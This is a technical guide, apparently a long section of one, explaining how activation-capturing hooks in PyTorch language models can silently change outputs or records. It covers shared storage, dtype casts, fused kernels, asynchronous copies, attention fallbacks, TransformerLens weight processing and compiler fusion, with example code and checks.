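Whether a chain of calls copies a tensor can depend on the machine. NumPy, Python's standard array library, has no bf16 format, so researchers often write `output.detach().float().cpu().numpy()`. For a bf16 model on a GPU, `float()` and `cpu()` both copy, so the resulting array is independent of the model's tensors, but for an fp32 model on a CPU, neither call copies. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.cpu* and *torch.Tensor.numpy*, `cpu()` returns the original tensor if it is already in CPU memory, and the array from `numpy()`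 shares storage with the tensor, so a change to either appears in both. Subtracting the mean from the array in place would then change the model's activations. The option `numpy(force=True)` does not guarantee a copy for a tensor on the CPU either.

When in doubt, a programmer can compare the addresses at which two tensors' storage begins:

```python
def shares_storage(a, b):
    return (a.untyped_storage().data_ptr()
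            == b.untyped_storage().data_ptr())
```

### A hook that is safe in bf16 and harmful in fp32

The next hook converts the output to fp32, perhaps because the author wants an accurate mean:

```python
def save_centred(module, inputs, output):
    x = output.float()
    x -= x.mean()
    captured.append(x)
```

According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.float*, `float()` is equivalent to `to(torch.float32)`, and according to *torch.Tensor.to*, `to` returns the tensor itself if it already has the requested dtype and device. Suppose the module produces [1, 2, 3, 6], whose mean is 3.

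In a bf16 model, `float()` creates a new fp32 tensor. The subtraction changes `x` to [−2, −1, 0, 3] but leaves `output` as [1, 2, 3, 6], so the hook records the intended values without affecting the model.

In an fp32 model, `float()` returns the same tensor, so `x` and `output` are the same object. The subtraction writes [−2, −1, 0, 3] into the model's tensor, and the next layer uses those values as input. The captured activations are the same as before, so someone who looks only at them will find nothing wrong.

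Researchers often switch to fp32 to find out whether rounding explains a discrepancy. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for contributors to a widely used interpretability library, lists running both sides of a comparison in fp32 as the first item on its checklist. A hook like this one could pass every test in bf16 and then corrupt the fp32 run meant to show whether rounding was the cause.

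The model's normalization layers affect how visible the corruption is. If the four numbers go straight into an RMSNorm with all weights equal to 1, the correct result is about [0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70] and the corrupted one is [−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60]. GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts each token's mean before rescaling, so it gives [−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60] for both the original and corrupted inputs.

The same cancellation happens in a full model if every module, and the final step that produces the logits, reads the residual stream through LayerNorm. The hook subtracts one constant from every number, and each LayerNorm removes the effect of that shift. The logits would therefore change only slightly, through rounding, and a researcher could easily dismiss the difference as numerical noise and miss that the hook was overwriting the model's activations. The same hook could change the logits substantially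 in an RMSNorm model, such as Llama or Qwen.

Either of two small changes makes the hook safe in any dtype. One is to write `x = x - x.mean()`, which creates a new tensor. The other is to write `x = output.to(torch.float32, copy=True)`, which forces a copy even when the dtype already matches. A hook that saves `x` without computing anything from it needs the copy, because in fp32 `x` would otherwise still be the model's tensor.

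### Casts that go back into the model

A hook meant only to read doesn't need to return a tensor, but some do, by accident or because the author adapted them from a hook that edits activations. If the hook also changes the returned tensor's dtype, the result depends on the direction of the conversion.

| What the hook returns | Model's dtype | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `output.float().bfloat16()` | bf16 | 3.140625 | 3.140625 |
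| `output.bfloat16().float()` | fp32 | 3.1415927 | 3.140625 |
| `output.bfloat16().half()` | fp16 | 1.0009765625 | 1 |
| `output.half().bfloat16()` | bf16 | 65,536 | infinity |

Converting bf16 to fp32 and back loses nothing. Both formats have 8 exponent bits, and fp32 has 16 more fraction bits, which the conversion fills with zeros. Converting back removes those zeros.

Converting a bf16 value to fp32 and back is sure to preserve it only if the hook computes nothing in between. Even a calculation that should cancel out can lose information. For example, if a hook converts the bf16 value 1.0078125 to fp32, adds 1,048,576 and then subtracts it, the result is 1, because fp32 values around a million are 0.125 apart and the addition rounds away the fraction. Less extreme calculations of this kind often return the original bf16 value, since fp32 errors are usually much smaller than the gap between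 neighbouring bf16 values, but this isn't guaranteed.

Converting fp32 values to bf16 and back can change them. Between 2 and 4, bf16 values are 0.015625 apart, so the fp32 approximation of π becomes 3.140625. Converting back to fp32 fills the lost bits with zeros. The relative error can reach about 0.4% for numbers of ordinary size, since half the gap just above 1 is 0.0039.

The 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16 can't represent all of each other's values. The smallest fp16 value above 1 becomes exactly 1 when converted to bf16. Converting from bf16 to fp16 can turn an activation above 65,504, the largest finite fp16 number, into infinity, and one infinity in the residual stream is usually enough to ruin the logits.

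A hook that returns `output.float()` in a bf16 model keeps every value the same but changes the tensor's dtype, which may affect the next operation. If that operation is a linear layer with bf16 weights, PyTorch normally raises a dtype mismatch error, so whoever wrote the hook finds the mistake immediately.

If the next operation is the addition to the residual stream, PyTorch may not raise an error, because it promotes the result to fp32 when it adds a bf16 tensor to an fp32 tensor. In the earlier sum of 256, 1 and 1, the residual stream holds 256 and the next two modules each add 1. In bf16 the total stays at 256. If a hook on the first module returns fp32, the residual stream becomes fp32 too, and the total reaches 258. This total is more accurate, but it differs from the unhooked model's.

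Whether the model then runs without an error depends on its code. Some normalization layers convert their result to the dtype of their weights, so the next linear layer receives bf16 and works normally while the residual stream stays in fp32. Autocast, a PyTorch feature that converts the inputs of certain operations, can hide the mismatch in the same way. If the model adds in place, with `h += mlp(norm(h))`, PyTorch stores the result in bf16, so the promotion doesn't last.

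### When the model overwrites the record

Shared storage can also corrupt the activation that a hook captures. If the hook saves `output.detach()` without cloning it, the saved tensor shares memory with the model's tensor, and the model may overwrite that memory later in the same forward pass. The captured activation is then wrong even though the logits are correct. PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* warns that in-place changes to either tensor will be visible in the other.

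Serving engines often fuse the residual addition and the normalization into one kernel, which is the first case to check. To save memory, this kernel may overwrite its two inputs with its two results. Suppose an MLP has produced [1, 2] and the residual stream contains [3, 4]. The kernel stores their sum, [4, 6], in the residual stream's memory. It then normalizes the sum, which gives [0.78, 1.18] if all weights are 1, and stores the result where the MLP's output was.

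A hook on the MLP that saved only a reference now holds [0.78, 1.18] under the label "MLP output". These values are actually the next module's input, which includes contributions from every earlier layer. A probe trained on them might work well, perhaps better than one trained on the real MLP output, and the researcher would credit the wrong part of the model. Comparing logits can't reveal the mistake because the model's output never changed.

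Models without fused kernels can overwrite a recorded activation too, for example with `h += ...` or an activation function with `inplace=True`. The TransformerLens guide lists an in-place operation on a hooked tensor as a possible cause when a new model fails the hook or gradient checks, and advises contributors to search the model's code for such operations.

Cloning inside the hook, before the model continues, prevents this. AWS Neuron's *Tensor Capture Design* describes a capture tool for Amazon's AI chips whose hooks clone and detach each tensor, then store it in a registry. The tool clears the registry before every forward pass, so an activation from one pass can't remain under the same name in the next. It writes nothing to disk during warm-up, when the engine runs the model on synthetic inputs.

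### Copies to the CPU that have not finished

Captured activations soon fill a GPU's memory, so many hooks move them to the CPU. An ordinary `output.cpu()` on a GPU tensor makes the Python program wait until the copy is complete. To avoid the wait, some authors write this instead:

```python
captured.append(output.detach().to("cpu", non_blocking=True))
```

With `non_blocking=True`, the call may return a CPU tensor before its data has arrived. The GPU works through a queue, and the CPU doesn't automatically wait for that queue before reading the tensor. In PyTorch's guide, Moens (2024) warns that `cuda_tensor.to("cpu", non_blocking=True).mean()` gives wrong output. Copying from the CPU to the GPU and then taking the mean there works correctly because the GPU finishes the copy before it starts the calculation.

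In the forum thread *Should we set non_blocking to True?*, a user found that a tensor copied with `non_blocking=True` did not equal the original. Another user suggested that the CPU had read memory that was still empty, and named `torch.cuda.synchronize()` as a way to wait for the transfer. A reply in *Is gpu_tensor.to('cpu', non_blocking=True) ever asynchronous?* confirms that these copies can continue after the call returns. They sometimes finish in time by luck, so the values may be correct in a short test but wrong in a longer run.

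The simplest remedy is to call `torch.cuda.synchronize()` once, after the forward pass and before any code reads the captured activations. The model can then run at nearly full speed because the program waits once rather than at every hook.

If the hook copies an activation on a separate CUDA stream, PyTorch makes the caller responsible for synchronizing the streams. Without synchronization, the copy may start before the model has finished computing the activation, or after the model has reused its memory. If the hook first clones the activation on the model's own stream, the model can safely reuse the original tensor's memory. The separate stream must still wait for the clone, and the program must keep the clone in memory until the copy has finished. The gain in speed is rarely worth this trouble in a local script.

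### A safe hook, line by line

The following version avoids the errors above for a model in eager mode:

```python
captured = {}

def make_hook(name):
    def save(module, inputs, output):
        x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        captured.setdefault(name, []).append(x.detach().clone())
        return None
    return save

handles = [layer.mlp.register_forward_hook(make_hook(f"mlp{i}"))
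           for i, layer in enumerate(model.layers)]
model.eval()
try:
    captured.clear()
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(tokens)
finally:
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()

records = {name: [x.cpu().float() for x in xs]
           for name, xs in captured.items()}
```

`make_hook` gives each layer its own hook function, which stores that layer's name. Hooks defined directly in a loop would all read the loop variable when they run, and by then it would hold the last layer's name.

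When a module returns several tensors in a tuple, as attention modules often do, the line that begins `x =` selects the first one without copying it. A researcher who needs another tensor, such as the attention weights, has to change the index. AWS Neuron's tool also captures only the first tensor.

In the next line, `clone()` gives the record its own memory before the model continues, so overwriting the model's tensor can't change the record, or vice versa. `detach()` matters little under `no_grad()` but keeps the hook safe if someone later uses it with gradients on. The line also calls `setdefault`, which caused trouble earlier, but this hook doesn't return its value. Each name has a list because the model calls the same module once per step when generating text.

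Python functions return `None` by default, but writing `return None` explicitly shows readers that the hook must not return anything else, and makes an accidental return less likely when someone edits the code.

The hook does no arithmetic or conversion. The last two lines move the clones to the CPU and convert them to fp32 after the forward pass. Any arithmetic, such as subtracting a mean, also belongs after the forward pass, where a careless in-place operation can change only the clones. The `finally` block removes the hooks even if the model stops with an error, so they can't stay attached during a later run meant to be unhooked.

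Cloning uses GPU memory. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 4,096 bf16 numbers per token, each clone takes about 82 MB, so 32 layers need 2.6 GB. If only the last token matters, `x[:, -1].detach().clone()` copies 8 KB per layer. The slice has to come before the clone, because a saved slice that isn't itself cloned keeps the whole 82 MB in memory. If the full activations don't fit, `x.detach().to("cpu", copy=True)` can replace the clone. It is slower but always creates a new tensor, even when the model runs on the CPU.

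### Detecting writes with version counters

PyTorch keeps a version counter for each tensor and normally raises it by one whenever an operation changes the tensor in place. It uses the counter to detect changes that would make gradients wrong, but the same number can reveal a hook that writes to the model's tensors. The following wrapper checks an existing hook for in-place edits, return values and random draws:

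```python
def checked(hook):
    def wrapper(module, inputs, output):
        outs = output if isinstance(output, tuple) else (output,)
        tensors = [t for t in (*inputs, *outs) if torch.is_tensor(t)]
        versions = [t._version for t in tensors]
        rng = torch.cuda.get_rng_state()
        result = hook(module, inputs, output)
        assert result is None, "returned a value"
        assert versions == [t._version for t in tensors], "wrote in place"
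        assert torch.equal(rng, torch.cuda.get_rng_state()), "drew randomly"
    return wrapper
```

The user registers `checked(save_centred)` instead of `save_centred`. In the `float()` example, the wrapper raises an error in an fp32 model but not in a bf16 model, so the check has to run with the same dtype and device as the real experiment. A full comparison of hooked and unhooked logits can catch the same errors, but the wrapper also identifies which hook caused them.

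The counter can also show whether the model later overwrote a saved reference. This hook keeps both the reference and a clone:

```python
saved = []
def save_both(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append((output, output._version, output.detach().clone()))

# after the forward pass:
for ref, version, copy in saved:
    print(ref._version == version, torch.equal(ref, copy))
```

If both values are `True`, the model did not change the memory. If both are `False`, an ordinary in-place operation changed it. If the version is the same but the contents differ, either something wrote to the memory without raising the counter, or the tensor contains NaN, a marker for invalid results that never equals itself.

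Several kinds of write can change a tensor without raising its counter. A custom GPU kernel may write directly to a memory address, and PyTorch then raises the counter only if the kernel's author has declared the change. This gap is serious because fused normalization kernels are often custom code. Changes made through a NumPy array or the older attribute `output.data` also leave the original tensor's counter unchanged. The forum post *In-place operation on chunked tensor does not increase tensor version* reports that splitting a tensor with `chunk()` and dividing one half in place did not raise the whole tensor's counter. The post is old, and current versions may behave differently. Still, comparing the tensor with a copy saved beforehand gives stronger evidence that the hook left it alone than checking the counter does.

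Version counters don't work for tensors created in inference mode, which many inference programs use instead of `no_grad()` because it skips some bookkeeping. According to PyTorch's notes on the C++ version, in-place operations on these tensors are guaranteed not to increment a counter. Reading `_version` on one raises the error "Inference tensors do not track version counter." The wrapper above would therefore stop at its third line rather than wrongly approve the hook.

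In a local script, the researcher can replace `inference_mode()` with `no_grad()` for the test. If the program has to stay in inference mode, the wrapper can clone the output before calling the hook and compare the two afterwards:

```python
before = output.clone()
hook(module, inputs, output)
assert torch.equal(output, before), "wrote in place"
```

This check needs extra memory for one activation at a time, and it also detects writes through NumPy, `.data` and custom kernels. If the hook starts work on another CUDA stream, the wrapper should synchronize before comparing, or the comparison may finish before the write happens.

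## Capture options and libraries that run different kernels

Even if a hook copies its tensor safely, the output can change, because requesting an activation may make the software use different kernels. The most common case is a request for attention weights. It can also happen when a library checks for hooks before choosing a kernel, or when a capture library runs its own version of the model.

### How fused and unfused attention compute the same result

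When attention compares a token's query with n keys, it gets the scores s₁ to sₙ. An operation called softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1, and attention uses the weights to average the values v₁ to vₙ:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ − m) / (exp(s₁ − m) + … + exp(sₙ − m))

output = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Here m is the largest score. Subtracting it prevents overflow and doesn't affect the weights, since it cancels out.

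An unfused implementation computes attention in separate steps and writes the full matrix of attention weights to memory between them. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* (Transformers 5.12.0 documentation) attributes the slowness of basic attention to this matrix. With 10,000 tokens and 32 attention heads, one layer's attention weights take 6.4 GB in bf16.

A fused kernel such as FlashAttention works through the keys in blocks. For each query, it keeps only the largest score so far, a running sum of exponentials and a running output. When a later block contains a larger score, the kernel rescales the sum and the output to match. Suppose the scores are 1, 2, 4 and 3, the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each block holds two keys.

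| Step | Largest score | Running sum | Running output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add scores 1 and 2 | 2 | e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.3679 | 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.679 |
| Rescale by e²⁻⁴ = 0.1353 | 4 | 0.1851 | 3.2046 |
| Add scores 4 and 3 | 4 | 0.1851 + 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.5530 | 3.2046 + 30 + 40e⁻¹ = 47.920 |

Dividing 47.920 by 1.5530 gives 30.856. The unfused method first finds the maximum of the whole row, then computes the weights 0.0321, 0.0871, 0.6439 and 0.2369, and also gives 30.856.

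The two methods round at different points. For the first key, the unfused method computes e⁻³ directly, while the fused kernel computes e⁻¹ and later multiplies it by e⁻². The fused kernel also groups the sums by block and divides once at the end, while the unfused method divides each weight before using it. In fp32, these differences usually change only the last few bits of the result.

In bf16 the gap can be larger, because an unfused implementation usually stores the scores in bf16 before the softmax. Between 16 and 32, bf16 values are 0.125 apart. If two keys have scores of 20.0625 and 20, the first rounds to 20, and the weights become 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.516 and 0.484. A fused kernel typically keeps the scores in fp32 and avoids this error.

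The table also shows why a fused kernel can't simply return the weights. The final weights for the first block depend on the maximum and the sum over all blocks, but the kernel has discarded the first block's scores by the time these are available. A program that needs the weights must compute them another way.

### What happens when a program requests the weights

In Transformers, a program requests the attention weights with `output_attentions=True`. The library's default attention is SDPA (scaled dot product attention), a PyTorch function that chooses among several implementations. The effect of the request has varied by version. According to documentation in an older change to the library, Hugging Face's *[BERT] Add support for sdpa*, SDPA doesn't support the option, and the library will print a warning and fall back to the unfused implementation. Transformers calls this implementation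 `"eager"`, which is not the same as PyTorch's eager mode.

In the discussion *Output logits differ significantly for differenet attn_implementations on image inputs*, a user reports that the logits change whenever this option is on, and suspects the switch to unfused attention. A missing warning doesn't rule out a switch. The Transformers contributor gante (2025) proposed silencing the fallback warning while a model is being compiled.

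The documentation for 5.12.0 explains how to choose an attention implementation but not what `output_attentions=True` does under SDPA. Three runs will settle the question for any installed version:

```python
model.set_attn_implementation("sdpa")
plain = model(tokens).logits
asked = model(tokens, output_attentions=True)
model.set_attn_implementation("eager")
unfused = model(tokens).logits
```

If `asked.logits` matches `unfused` bit for bit but differs from `plain`, the library switched implementations. If the second run stops with an error or returns no weights, the user has to select the unfused implementation explicitly.

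A fallback can also introduce a bug. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* repaired the Llama code and several models that had copied it, including Gemma and OLMo. It also added tests that the SDPA and unfused outputs match when a program requests the attention weights. The likely cause is that the unfused code needs a mask tensor to apply the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones, while SDPA can apply the mask without one. A simple test for such a bug is to change the last token of a prompt and compare the logits at the earlier positions, which should stay the same in a causal model.

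PyTorch's own attention module has a similar option, `need_weights`. According to PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention* reference page for version 2.14, the option is on by default, and programmers should set it to `False` to use the optimized SDPA function. A model that keeps the default already computes the weights, so a hook can copy them from the second element of the output tuple without changing the arithmetic. By default, these weights are averaged over all heads. If the model's code passes `need_weights=False`, a capture tool that changes it to `True` also changes how the module computes attention.

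### Capturing weights without changing only one run

A researcher who needs attention weights can load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` for both the hooked and unhooked runs, so that both use unfused attention. This isolates the effect of the hook, but the result applies only to the unfused model. If the behaviour under study first appeared with fused attention, the researcher should check that it still occurs with unfused attention.

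The attention implementation should be set explicitly because defaults change. In the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user traced a change in GPT-2's output to the upgrade from version 4.41.0 to 4.42.0. Another user suggested that SDPA had become the default, and selecting `"eager"` fixed the problem. The outputs differed only at masked padding positions, so logit comparisons should exclude them.

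The alternative is to keep the fused kernel, capture the queries and keys, and recompute the weights afterwards. In models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama, a hook on the query or key projection runs too early, because the model rotates both vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position before it compares them. Transformers lets users register their own attention function, which receives the rotated vectors:

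```python
from transformers.masking_utils import sdpa_mask
from transformers.integrations.sdpa_attention import sdpa_attention_forward
from transformers import AttentionInterface, AttentionMaskInterface

qk = {}
def sdpa_capture(module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs):
    qk[module.layer_idx] = (query.detach().clone(), key.detach().clone())
    return sdpa_attention_forward(
        module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs)

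AttentionInterface.register("sdpa_capture", sdpa_capture)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("sdpa_capture", sdpa_mask)
model.set_attn_implementation("sdpa_capture")
```

The function copies two tensors and passes the originals to the usual SDPA code. Hugging Face warns that without the second `register` line, the library creates no mask and passes `None` to the attention function, which can silently drop the causal or padding constraints. Some of the library's code might also treat the name `"sdpa"` specially, so the logits still need to be compared with those from a plain `"sdpa"` run.

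For an unpadded prompt processed in one forward pass, the following code recomputes the weights of the sixth layer:

```python
q, k = (t.float() for t in qk[5])
k = k.repeat_interleave(q.shape[1] // k.shape[1], dim=1)
scores = q @ k.transpose(-1, -2) / q.shape[-1] ** 0.5
future = torch.ones_like(scores, dtype=torch.bool).triu(1)
weights = scores.masked_fill(future, float("-inf")).softmax(-1)
```

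The second line is for models where several query heads share one key head. If a model scales or caps its scores differently, or limits attention to a window of recent tokens, the code needs to do the same.

This method also saves memory during the run. With 32 query heads and 8 key heads of 128 numbers each, the queries and keys for 10,000 tokens take about 100 MB per layer in bf16, compared with 6.4 GB for the attention weights. The researcher can then compute only the rows of attention weights they need, such as the last token's.

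The recomputed weights are close to those implied by the fused kernel but not bitwise identical, partly because the placement of the scaling factor affects rounding. In *Using hook to get the gradient of attention map in nn.MultiheadAttention*, a forum user rewrote PyTorch's attention function in Python to get the weights. The rewrite divides both the queries and the keys by the fourth root of the head size, which in exact arithmetic equals dividing the scores by the square root of the head size. For a head size of 64, dividing the scores by 8 is exact because it changes only the exponent, while dividing the queries and keys by 2.83 rounds nearly every number. These errors affect the recomputed weights but can't change the logits, because the model has already finished running.

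In a compiled model, copying the queries and keys can itself change the output, as Yu and colleagues found.

### Layers that check for hooks

PyTorch's `TransformerEncoderLayer`, a ready-made layer for encoder models, has a fast path that runs the whole layer in one call to optimized code. In version 2.6.0, PyTorch's *transformer.py* turns off the fast path if it finds a forward or pre-forward hook on the layer or any module inside it. The layer then runs its attention, normalization and linear modules separately. Without this check, hooks on the inner modules would never run, because the single call bypasses those modules. PyTorch's *TransformerEncoderLayer*, the reference page for version 2.11, doesn't mention hooks in its list of conditions for the fast path.

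A hook that does nothing can therefore change the last bits of the output here. Only the layer that contains the hook leaves the fast path, so with one hook in the sixth layer of a 12-layer encoder, the other 11 layers can stay on it. The check for hooks misses global hooks because PyTorch stores them separately from the hooks on individual modules. The layer then keeps its fast path, and the global hook records the layer's output but nothing from the modules inside it.

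To compare like with like, the researcher can call `torch.backends.mha.set_fastpath_enabled(False)` before both runs. An empty hook on the same module helps to find the cause of a difference:

```python
handle = module.register_forward_hook(lambda m, i, o: None)
```

If the output with the empty hook differs from the unhooked output but matches the output with the capture hook, the presence of a hook, rather than the capture code, caused the change.

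Most language models in Transformers, including Llama and GPT-2, define their own layers and don't go through this check. The check matters mainly for models built directly from PyTorch's transformer classes.

### Memory layout and alignment

Two tensors can hold the same values in different memory layouts, and a library's choice of kernel may depend on the layout. A hook that returns `output.clone()` changes no values but can change the layout.

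Suppose a module computes queries, keys and values together, 12,288 numbers per token, and returns only the first 4,096 as a view. Consecutive rows of the view start 12,288 numbers apart. A clone packs the rows together, so they start 4,096 apart. This spacing is called the leading dimension, and changing it alone can change the result of some NVIDIA matrix routines.

Memory alignment can also affect which kernel runs. A GPU can load several neighbouring numbers at once if their address is a multiple of, say, 16 bytes. A bf16 slice that skips the first number of an aligned tensor starts 2 bytes past such an address, while its clone normally starts at an aligned address and could qualify for a faster kernel. Alignment can affect attention in PyTorch too. According to a comment in its transformer code, when a hint that the mask is causal doesn't match the mask provided, alignment and the GPU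 model are among the factors that decide whether attention uses the mask or the hint.

These mechanisms can cause a change but don't always do so. If a clone has the same layout and alignment as the original, the library won't choose a different kernel for either of those reasons. A hook that returns `None` avoids the issue. If a tool has to return a tensor, the researcher can compare `x.stride()` and `x.data_ptr() % 16` for the original and its replacement. Restricting attention to one implementation with `sdpa_kernel` also helps, because PyTorch then raises an error if that implementation can't handle the input.

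### TransformerLens and the original model

TransformerLens has two ways to run a model. The older one, `HookedTransformer`, loads the trained weights into the library's own transformer code and by default rewrites them to make the model easier to interpret. The defaults in this table come from TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*.

| Default change to the weights | Effect on captured activations |
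|---|---|
| Merges LayerNorm's learned weights and biases into the next linear layer | Normalized values lack the learned scale and shift |
| Centres the weights that write to the residual stream | The residual stream loses each token's mean |
| Moves each head's value bias into the layer's output bias | Each head's values lack a constant |
| Centres the matrix that produces the logits | All logits at a position shift by the same amount |

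In exact arithmetic, none of these changes affects the model's probabilities. The value bias can move because attention weights add up to 1, so a constant added to every value passes through the weighted average unchanged. The shift in the logits cancels in the softmax, so [3, 1, 2] and [1, −1, 0] give the same probabilities. Removing the residual stream's mean is safe only because LayerNorm would subtract it anyway, so this step doesn't suit RMSNorm models, which don't subtract the mean.

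In floating-point arithmetic, merging weights changes the rounding. For example, suppose an activation and a LayerNorm weight are both 1.0078125, a linear weight is 1.5, and each product is rounded to bf16. Multiplying the activation by the LayerNorm weight and then by the linear weight gives 1.5234375, whereas merging the two weights first gives 1.53125.

`HookedTransformer` also loads models in fp32 unless the user asks for another dtype, and by default it adds a beginning-of-sequence token to text prompts. A comparison with the original model should use the same token IDs and dtype for both. `from_pretrained_no_processing` turns off the changes to the weights, but the model still runs in TransformerLens's own code, so its outputs may not match the original's bit for bit.

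Comparing `HookedTransformer` with the Hugging Face model can therefore show that the two compute nearly the same probabilities, but not whether a hook changed anything, because their outputs will probably differ in some bits even without one. A researcher can test the hook by running `HookedTransformer` with and without it. If the outputs match, the hook didn't change them, but the captured activations may still differ from those of the original model. For instance, a probe trained on the original residual stream may receive inputs with a different mean.

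TransformerLens 3.0 deprecates `HookedTransformer` in favor of `TransformerBridge`, which keeps the Hugging Face weights by default. According to TransformerLens, the logits and activations match Hugging Face's, and the match is bit-for-bit for Mamba, a family of models without attention. For other models, the library's debugging guide allows for small rounding differences, and it advises contributors to use unfused attention on both sides of a comparison.

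With the default weights, comparing `TransformerBridge` with the Hugging Face model is more informative. If the logits are bitwise identical while the bridge captures activations, neither the bridge nor its hooks changed the output for that prompt. If they differ, running the bridge without capture shows whether the hooks are responsible. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the numerics of `HookedTransformer`, so the comparison then has the same limits as one using `HookedTransformer`. Setting `no_processing=True` leaves the weights unprocessed. TransformerLens recommends this for a first check because it separates errors in the forward pass from errors in the weight processing.

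## Hooks in compiled models

In eager mode, a module's output is already in GPU memory when a hook copies it. A compiled model may never write that output to memory, and a hook that reads it can change where the model rounds. The compiled code may also skip the hook, in which case the hooked and unhooked logits match but the comparison hasn't tested the hook.

`torch.compile` compiles PyTorch models. On the first call to a compiled model, its Dynamo component traces the Python code and collects the tensor operations into a graph. A second component, Inductor, turns the graph into kernels, fusing operations where it can. Later calls run these kernels instead of the original Python code.

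### How fusion moves the rounding

Fusion saves time mainly by avoiding trips to GPU memory. A fused kernel keeps intermediate values in registers, small and fast stores beside the GPU's arithmetic circuits, usually in fp32. According to *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, which documents a compiler for Huawei's AI chips, every operator in eager mode rounds its result to fp16 or bf16, while a fused kernel rounds only when its final results leave the kernel. Inductor can also round less than eager mode, and PyTorch doesn't guarantee that the two match numerically, according to *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum.

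The following function adds 2⁻⁹, which is 0.001953125, and then subtracts 1:

```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 2**-9
    return y - 1
```

Suppose `x` is a bf16 tensor containing 1. The exact sum is 1.001953125, but the next bf16 value above 1 is 1.0078125, so storing `y` in bf16 rounds it to 1.

| How `f` runs | Value used in the subtraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 1 | 0 |
| Compiled into one fused kernel | 1.001953125 | 0.001953125 |
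| Compiled, with `y` written to memory for a hook and read back | 1 | 0 |

The hook does not modify `y`, but with it the compiled function loses its whole answer and returns the same result as the eager one. A researcher who compared the hooked compiled model with an unhooked eager model would see a match and miss the change, so both runs need the same compiler and settings.

A capture doesn't always cause this loss. A fused kernel can write a rounded copy of `y` to memory and continue with the unrounded value in its register. The output then stays at 0.001953125, but the captured value is 1, which isn't the value the model used. Inductor can do this with an ordinary copy because it can fuse the copy with the surrounding operations. But a custom operator is opaque to Inductor, so Inductor must write the tensor to memory before the operator starts. The next operation may then read the rounded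 tensor from memory too.

*XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes a program on Google's TPU chips that gave wrong results because fusion removed a rounding step. The program converted an fp32 number to fp16 and subtracted the result from the original to measure the rounding error. For 1.0001, fp16 gives 1, so the remainder should be 0.0001. The fused kernel kept the number in 32-bit registers, skipped the conversion and returned 0. When engineers forced 16-bit rounding in that kernel alone, the remainders were correct bit for bit. A hook that made the program store the fp16 value would probably also have forced the rounding, so the bug might have disappeared when someone used a hook to debug it.

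Storing a value in fp32 can also change a result, though less often. GPUs have a fused multiply-add (FMA) instruction, which computes *ab* + *c* and rounds once at the end. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) lists the use of FMA among the choices that can change a kernel's result. When *a* = 1 + 2⁻¹², FMA computes *a*² − (1 + 2⁻¹¹) as 2⁻²⁴, which is exact. If a hook makes the program store *a*² in fp32 first, *a*² rounds to 1 + 2⁻¹¹ and the subtraction gives 0.

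Inductor may also compute the same intermediate value twice, in two kernels, when it estimates that recomputing the value is faster than storing it. In a softmax example in the developer forum post, Inductor repeats a division, a subtraction and an exponential. If the two kernels round differently, the model uses two slightly different versions of one activation. A hook that forces the value into memory can make the model use only one version.

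Tiny numerical differences from fusion can change generated text. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) tested fused kernels that rounded once where PyTorch rounds twice and added numbers in a different order, which changed some elements by one or two units in the last place. These kernels changed more answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than the paper's exact set of kernels did.

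### What DMI-Lib's capture points changed

The most direct published evidence on capturing activations in compiled models comes from DMI-Lib, a tool by Yu and colleagues. A programmer can insert a small module called a HookPoint at any line of a model's code. The HookPoint passes the tensor to DMI-Lib's copy operator, which starts a GPU kernel that copies the data into a ring buffer. This buffer is a fixed block of GPU memory that the tool reuses after moving the older contents to the CPU. The model doesn't wait for Python or the CPU at the capture point.

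Yu and colleagues describe each HookPoint as a barrier, because it forces the tensor into GPU memory. Their results for Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM, point by point, compare the output with the unhooked model's:

| Captured tensor | Output in bf16 | Output in fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Different | Identical |
| Values | Identical | Identical |
| Result of the attention kernel, output of the attention module | Identical | Identical |
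| Attention scores and weights | Not accessible | Not accessible |
| MLP input, activations and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalization, logits | Identical | Identical |

The fp32 model also gave identical output with captures on the residual stream and at the normalization layers inside each block. Hooks could not capture the attention scores and weights because the attention was fused.

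Most of the harmless points in the table are inputs or outputs of a matrix multiplication or of the attention kernel. Engines normally store those tensors in bf16 anyway, so the copy adds no rounding. Qwen3 normalizes queries and keys and then rotates them before attention, but does neither to values. A compiler can combine the normalization and rotation in one kernel. *Sol-H3* (2026) does this to speed up a different model, and notes that changes to intermediate precision can stop such fusions from matching eager mode bit for bit. A capture between the two steps would force the normalized queries and keys into bf16 before the rotation. This probably explains the Qwen3 result, but the table does not prove it.

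The fp32 column is consistent with the rounding explanation, because storing an fp32 value in fp32 doesn't round it. It is also evidence against a change in the order of addition, which would probably have changed the fp32 output too. But the fp32 model may have used different kernels and fusions from the bf16 model, which weakens the comparison. The FMA example shows that identical fp32 output isn't guaranteed for every capture point.

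The measurements cover only one small dense model and come from the tool's own developers. The table gives only a yes or no for each point, and Yu and colleagues leave the detailed analysis of the affected cases to supplementary material. Testing points individually also does not predict the effect of many at once. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that the tool's fullest setting, which includes the queries and keys, runs HookPoints roughly 438 times per forward pass on the larger Qwen3-4B.

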